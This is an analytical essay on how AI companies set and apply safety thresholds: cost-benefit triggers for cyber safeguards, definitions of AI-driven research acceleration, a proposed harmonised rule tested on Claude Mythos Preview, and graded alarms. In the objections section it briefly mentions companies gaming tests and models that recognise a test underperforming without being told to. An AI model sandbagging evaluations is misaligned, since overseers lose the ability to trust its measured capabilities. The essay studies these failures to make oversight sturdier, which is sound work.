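Suppose a company tracks an index of its models' hacking ability. Checking the identity of everyone who uses the strongest features would cost $2 million a month and prevent 80% of serious attacks, each of which would do $200 million of damage. The checks are worth their cost once the chance of such an attack exceeds 2/(200 × 0.8), or 1.25% a month. Suppose also that this chance is 0.1% at an index score of 100 and doubles with every 5 points.

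| Index score | Chance of an attack per month | Harm prevented per month | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | $0.2 million | $2 million |
| 110 | 0.4% | $0.6 million | $2 million |
| 115 | 0.8% | $1.3 million | $2 million |
| 120 | 1.6% | $2.6 million | $2 million |

The threshold is about 118, although the curve shows no change there. It is not very sensitive to errors in the estimates. Doubling the damage from $200 million to $400 million would lower it by 5 points, or six months of progress at 10 points a year. When experts disagree about the probability, the decision should depend on the average of their estimates rather than the most common one. If nine equally credible experts say 0.2% and a tenth says 15%, the average is 1.7%, and the company should act.

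*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to real cyberattacks. For ransomware against large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI. In their calculation, a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview adds 10% more attempts, 60% of the extra attempts succeed, and each success costs $4 million, so the extra harm is $12 billion a year. Across ten kinds of attack, the extra harm comes to $67.9 billion a year if the model is open to the public. To bring this below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. They take the $1 billion figure from a Californian law, which applies it to damage from a single incident rather than a yearly total.

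Anterola and colleagues stress that these inputs are illustrative guesses. By the same method, a model that never completes AISI's 32-step network attack would still add about $50 billion, so a $1 billion threshold can't separate Mythos Preview from much weaker models. It can separate ways of releasing a model, because the estimate for Mythos Preview falls to $0.3 billion if only vetted users have access. That figure depends on how well the vetting works, which nobody has measured.

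### Why the trigger has to come earlier

In the example, the identity checks should be running when the index reaches 118. If the company starts to build them only then, they will be late. The trigger has to allow for the time it takes to notice the crossing and the time it takes to prepare:

trigger = line − pace × (detection delay + preparation time) − allowance for noise

Suppose testing takes three months and building the checks takes six. At 10 points a year, the index rises 7.5 points in those nine months, so the trigger drops from 118.2 to 110.7. If a score has a standard error of 1.5 points, lowering the trigger by another 2.5 points gives 95% confidence that the true value isn't above 110.7. The company should therefore start work at a measured score of about 108, when the monthly chance of an attack is a quarter of the level that justifies the checks.

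A margin fixed in points covers less time when progress speeds up. At 20 points a year, 7.5 points last four and a half months instead of nine, and the trigger would have to fall to about 101 to keep the nine months. Whoever sets a margin should therefore state it in months and recalculate its size in points whenever the pace changes.

Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, included a sixfold buffer in scale between the models it had tested and those that might be dangerous. If effective scale grew ninefold a year, a figure that Anthropic uses as an illustration, sixfold growth would take about ten months. Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024, admitting that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer and that it could not confidently predict how close a model was to a threshold with its techniques. It now relies on informal estimates. These may protect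 just as well, but outsiders can't check how much margin is left.

### The companies' lines for AI research

Automated AI research has no precedent from which to estimate how likely or how large its harms would be. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have therefore tied their thresholds for it mainly to the pace of AI progress.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets a threshold with two alternative conditions. One is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The other is that Anthropic observes or expects a doubled rate of progress, plausibly due in large part to automated research, and that the trend seems likely to lead to greater acceleration. A doubled rate means two years' worth of baseline progress in one year, not that researchers are twice as productive.

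The OpenAI wording that Anterola and colleagues quote dates from April 2025, and the Google DeepMind wording dates from September 2025. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules.

| Company | Trigger | What someone could measure | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all research staff, or progress doubles because of AI | Pace of progress, cost of AI labour | Pace without AI, cause of the doubling, whether it will continue |
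| OpenAI | A new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Time between models | What counts as a generation, how long "several months" is |
| Google DeepMind | A model speeds up development so much that progress accelerates substantially from historical rates | Pace of progress | What "substantially" means, which historical rates |

OpenAI's threshold is the easiest to measure because it specifies a factor and a baseline year. Google DeepMind's does not specify a factor, so two people with the same data could disagree about whether the company had crossed it.

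Anthropic's baseline has become harder to measure. Up to version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic compared progress with that of 2018–2024. By April 2026, it used the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, which nobody can observe. The July version adds a second comparison, with the fastest progress Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three model generations.

Since the July change, Anthropic no longer counts it as a crossing when AI only offsets a slowdown in human research, because the two effects could go on cancelling out. For example, if people alone would now gain 7 points a year but AI keeps the company at its old pace of 15, progress is more than twice what it would be without AI, but it isn't accelerating. Excluding this case fits a threshold meant to detect runaway feedback. But the threshold now also rises whenever people speed up progress by themselves.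 If human-led research raised the pace from 15 to 22 points a year for three generations, the threshold would move from 30 to 44.

Even a well-defined line is hard to apply when the indicator is close to it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic put its acceleration in August at less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the unredacted figures, calculated 1.97 and thought it plausible that the company had crossed the line by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. No existing index can distinguish 1.97 from 2. Outsiders also can't repeat the calculation, because Anthropic withheld part of the evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details would show competitors how to go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is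 Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

### Five times the usual pace for three months

Anterola and colleagues propose one rule that all three companies could accept. A company crosses the line if a model causes AI progress to be at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. They chose these numbers because they read OpenAI's "several months" as three, which makes its threshold equal to Anthropic's in one respect. Measured in years of baseline progress, the extra gain is the same:

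(5 − 1) × 0.25 = (2 − 1) × 1

If the baseline is 12 points a year, a company at twice that pace gains 24 points in a year, 12 more than usual. A company at five times the baseline pace gains 15 points in three months instead of the usual 3, so it is also 12 ahead. If capability instead grows exponentially at a baseline rate of r per year, both companies end up ahead of the trend by a factor of e^r.

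OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds require the same amount of extra progress if "several" months means three and the pace in 2024 matched the 2018–2024 average. If "several" means six, OpenAI's threshold would require twice as much extra progress as Anthropic's.

A company that runs at five times the baseline for three months and at the baseline for the other nine averages twice the baseline over the year, so it meets both the harmonised threshold and Anthropic's measure of pace. A company that runs at four times the baseline for a whole year gains three extra years of normal progress, compared with one extra year at twice the baseline, but doesn't cross the harmonised threshold. Anterola and colleagues present their rule as a minimum and leave companies free to set stricter ones.

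To apply the rule, an auditor takes three steps:

1. Choose a measure of capability. Anterola and colleagues prefer the ECI, because METR's time horizon was close to saturation by May 2026.
2. Fit a line to the company's scores over a fixed period. Its slope is the baseline, r₀.
3. Divide the gain between the newest frontier model and an earlier one by the time between them, and compare the result with r₀.

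In symbols, the company has crossed the line if

(Cₙ − Cₙ₋ₖ)/(tₙ − tₙ₋ₖ) ≥ 5r₀ and tₙ − tₙ₋ₖ ≥ 3 months

where C is a model's score and t its release date. The auditor normally starts with the company's previous frontier model (k = 1) and goes further back if that one is less than three months old. Otherwise a company that released a model every two months could never cross the line.

The high factor is easier to distinguish from noise over a short period. With a baseline of 16 points a year, doubling the rate for a year or multiplying it by five for three months puts a company 16 points above where the baseline rate would have. If each score has 1.5 points of noise, the difference between two scores has about 2.1 points, so noise is very unlikely to produce either result. Doubling the rate for only three months would add just 4 points, which noise could produce.

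### The Mythos Preview calculation

Anterola and colleagues tested the rule on Claude Mythos Preview, using scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out only 61 days earlier, so they went back to Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview scored 161 and Opus 4.5 scored 145, a gain of 16 points in 134 days:

16/134 × 365 = 43.6 points a year

For the baseline, they took the gain from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also 16 points, but over 357 days:

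16/357 × 365 = 16.4 points a year

The ratio is 2.66, so Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold. It would have needed to gain 30 points instead of 16. Ignoring the three-month minimum and using Opus 4.6 as the comparison gives a ratio of 3.29. Anterola and colleagues read the scores from a chart, but errors of one point in each score would only move the main ratio to between about 2.1 and 3.4.

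The choice of baseline matters more. Using the 13.6 points a year from Anthropic's updated trend line gives a ratio of 43.6/13.6, or 3.2. (This mixes two versions of the index, so it only illustrates the effect.) Claude 3 Opus came out in March 2024, just before the break that Epoch AI found. If progress in Anthropic's models also sped up 1.85-fold at that point, an earlier baseline would be about 8.8 points a year and the ratio would be 4.9, almost at the threshold.

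Someone who can choose the baseline after seeing the scores can therefore largely determine the result. Anthropic's slope ratio has the same problem with its break date. The baseline must also stay fixed. Suppose a company's pace grows by half every year, from 16 points to 24, 36, 54 and 81. An auditor who compares each year with the previous one will always find a ratio of 1.5 and never raise an alarm, but the ratio to the first year's pace passes 5 after four years.

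### Objections to the rule

Because the rule relies on finished models, an even more capable assistant is already at work by the time the ratio reaches 5. Anterola and colleagues reply that this makes the rule conservative, and therefore a minimum that every company should be willing to accept. The rule is unlikely to raise false alarms, but it is not cautious about safety, because it triggers late. Anthropic's wording counts a doubling that the company expects as well as one it observes, which avoids some of this delay but makes the decision depend on forecasts.

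Companies can also change the ratio by shifting release dates. A model that gained 30 points in 134 days would have a ratio of 5.0, but holding it back for another 60 days would lower the ratio to 3.4. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date when a model becomes available inside the company, and they suggest outside audits where that date is secret. The choice of date matters even without any manipulation. The ratio is 3.9 instead of 2.66 if measured to 24 February 2026, when Anthropic was already using an early version of Mythos Preview. That is somewhat too high, because the early version may have scored lower and Anthropic had also used Opus 4.5 internally before releasing it.

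Another difficulty is the choice of benchmarks. Anterola and colleagues point to tests by Ho and colleagues in which the slope of the ECI was fairly robust to that choice. This is reassuring for the long-run trend, but the rule depends on two or three scores at the frontier, where few benchmarks are hard enough. The best remedy is to choose several sets of benchmarks in advance, calculate the ratio with each, and publish all the results.

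Finally, companies have a reason to manipulate any number that triggers burdensome duties. A company could put less effort into getting the best performance out of a model during safety tests, or leave out the benchmarks on which it improved most. Models that recognise a test could also underperform without being told to. But companies want high scores for their advertising, and an auditor can compare the advertised scores with the safety test results. Private benchmarks run by outsiders would make manipulation harder still.

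The rule also doesn't identify the cause of an acceleration, although the companies' thresholds concern acceleration due to AI. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether computing grew unusually fast over the same period. They add that faster progress may call for more safety measures whatever its cause, because it leaves less time to prepare.

### Acting before the answer is known

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the higher of two levels in its framework. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing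 the model to selected customers but reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers.

OpenAI had therefore begun to act 25 days before it reached a finding. The level leaves room for judgement. Under the 2025 wording, a model can qualify by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, but the wording includes no number for "many".

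Showing that a model has crossed a threshold is a very different standard from being unable to rule it out. Suppose the threshold is success in at least 10% of attempts at some attack, and testers make 20 attempts.

| Successes in 20 attempts | Can testers rule out a rate of 10%? | Have they shown a rate above 10%? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no |
| 1 to 4 | no | no |
| 5 or more | no | yes |

If a model fails all 20 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence), so testers can't rule out that it has crossed a 10% threshold. They would need 29 failures in a row to do that. A company has a reason to test more if its policy is to act unless it can rule out a crossing, and a reason to test less if it acts only once a crossing is proven.

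The stricter standard can become impractical as models approach a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed its AI research threshold was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. In April, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed it, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

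In November, Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company first warned in its share prospectus that it might meet the threshold imminently. According to Zinner, it then stated in an amendment of 10 November that it had done so, based on its overall pace and what it expects from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows a decision based on expectations. However, Anthropic did not identify the future models in the filing or say how much acceleration it expects, and METR was not allowed to publish some of the forecasts. Anthropic made the decision before there was any public proof of a doubling, as an early trigger is meant to allow, but outsiders have little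 evidence for judging whether the timing was right.

### Graded responses

A single line forces a choice between doing nothing and doing everything. The cost rule suggests several lines instead, because cheap precautions are worth taking at lower probabilities. In the earlier example, the company could add its precautions one at a time:

| Step | Extra cost per month | Extra share of attacks prevented | Worth taking above | Index score |
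|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep fuller logs | $0.1 million | 10% | 0.5% a month | 112 |
| Check users' identity | $2 million | 80% | 1.25% a month | 118 |
| Withdraw the features | $9 million | the last 10% | 45% a month | 144 |

With a series of graduated thresholds, a mistake about any one of them does less harm. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger less demanding measures. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that once the company crosses the existing threshold, it commits to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap. These include logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for threats. The policy also requires outside review of risk reports on models that cross the threshold if the public version leaves out important information.

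Anthropic added two milder measures at the end of November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, and that it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a generation takes six months, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most 8%, while 60 to 90 days could lengthen it by a third to a half. The real effect would be smaller because research continues with the older model during the wait. The 14-day wait does little to slow recursive self-improvement, but it gives staff time to test a model before it influences its successors, and Anthropic can extend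 it.

### Several indicators, and when to lift an alarm

A single indicator can fail or be manipulated, so a threshold rule can use several. Suppose three independent indicators each have a 5% false-alarm rate and 60% power.

| Alarm when | False alarms | Power |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen indicator signals | 5% | 60% |
| Any of the three signals | 14% | 94% |
| At least two signal | 0.7% | 65% |
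| All three signal | 0.01% | 22% |

Requiring two of three indicators to cross their thresholds gives fewer false alarms and fewer missed changes than relying on one. A team could take steps that need few resources when any one indicator crosses its threshold, and wait for at least two before taking steps that need many. The advantage of combining indicators shrinks if they overlap. A benchmark index, a controlled trial of AI's effect on research and a record of how staff use computing would overlap less than three benchmark indices.

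A team also needs a rule for ending an alarm. If an indicator's true level is exactly at the threshold, noise will put about half the readings above it, and an alarm that follows each monthly reading will switch on or off about six times a year. Ending the alarm at a lower level than the one that triggers it reduces this switching. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points and the true level stays at 50, an alarm that starts at 50 and ends only below 46 will stay on for about 44 months on average.

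Anthropic's biology trials show how this problem could arise with real models. Anterola and colleagues report that experts with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. The figure was 1.97 for Opus 4.5, just below the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Testers then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. With samples this small, the order of the three models may be luck, and adding or removing a safeguard after each result would be a response to noise. Such a safeguard should be lifted only after a test with enough power to detect the danger gives a lower score, or after better protection has replaced it.

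### Writing the rule before the data arrive

A rule written before anyone has seen the scores can specify the indicator, baseline, factor, minimum period, response and decision-maker. It should also specify what happens if the evidence is inconclusive, which is the most likely result near the threshold.

Companies can still change such a rule. *responsible scaling policy v3*, a personal commentary on Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, predicts that the move away from hard commitments will upset some readers, but points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. The company then changed the definition of its AI research threshold on 2 April, five days before it published its verdict on Mythos Preview, and again in July. It describes the April change as mostly a clarification and says the threshold has been hard to put into practice. The July version made the threshold harder to cross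 in some cases, but Anthropic still declared four months later that it had crossed it, which is some evidence that it did not revise the wording to avoid that result.

Some revisions are necessary because benchmarks saturate and definitions turn out to have gaps. To limit suspicion about a revision, a company can apply the new definition only to models whose scores it hasn't yet seen. It can also publish results under both the old and new definitions for at least one more model.
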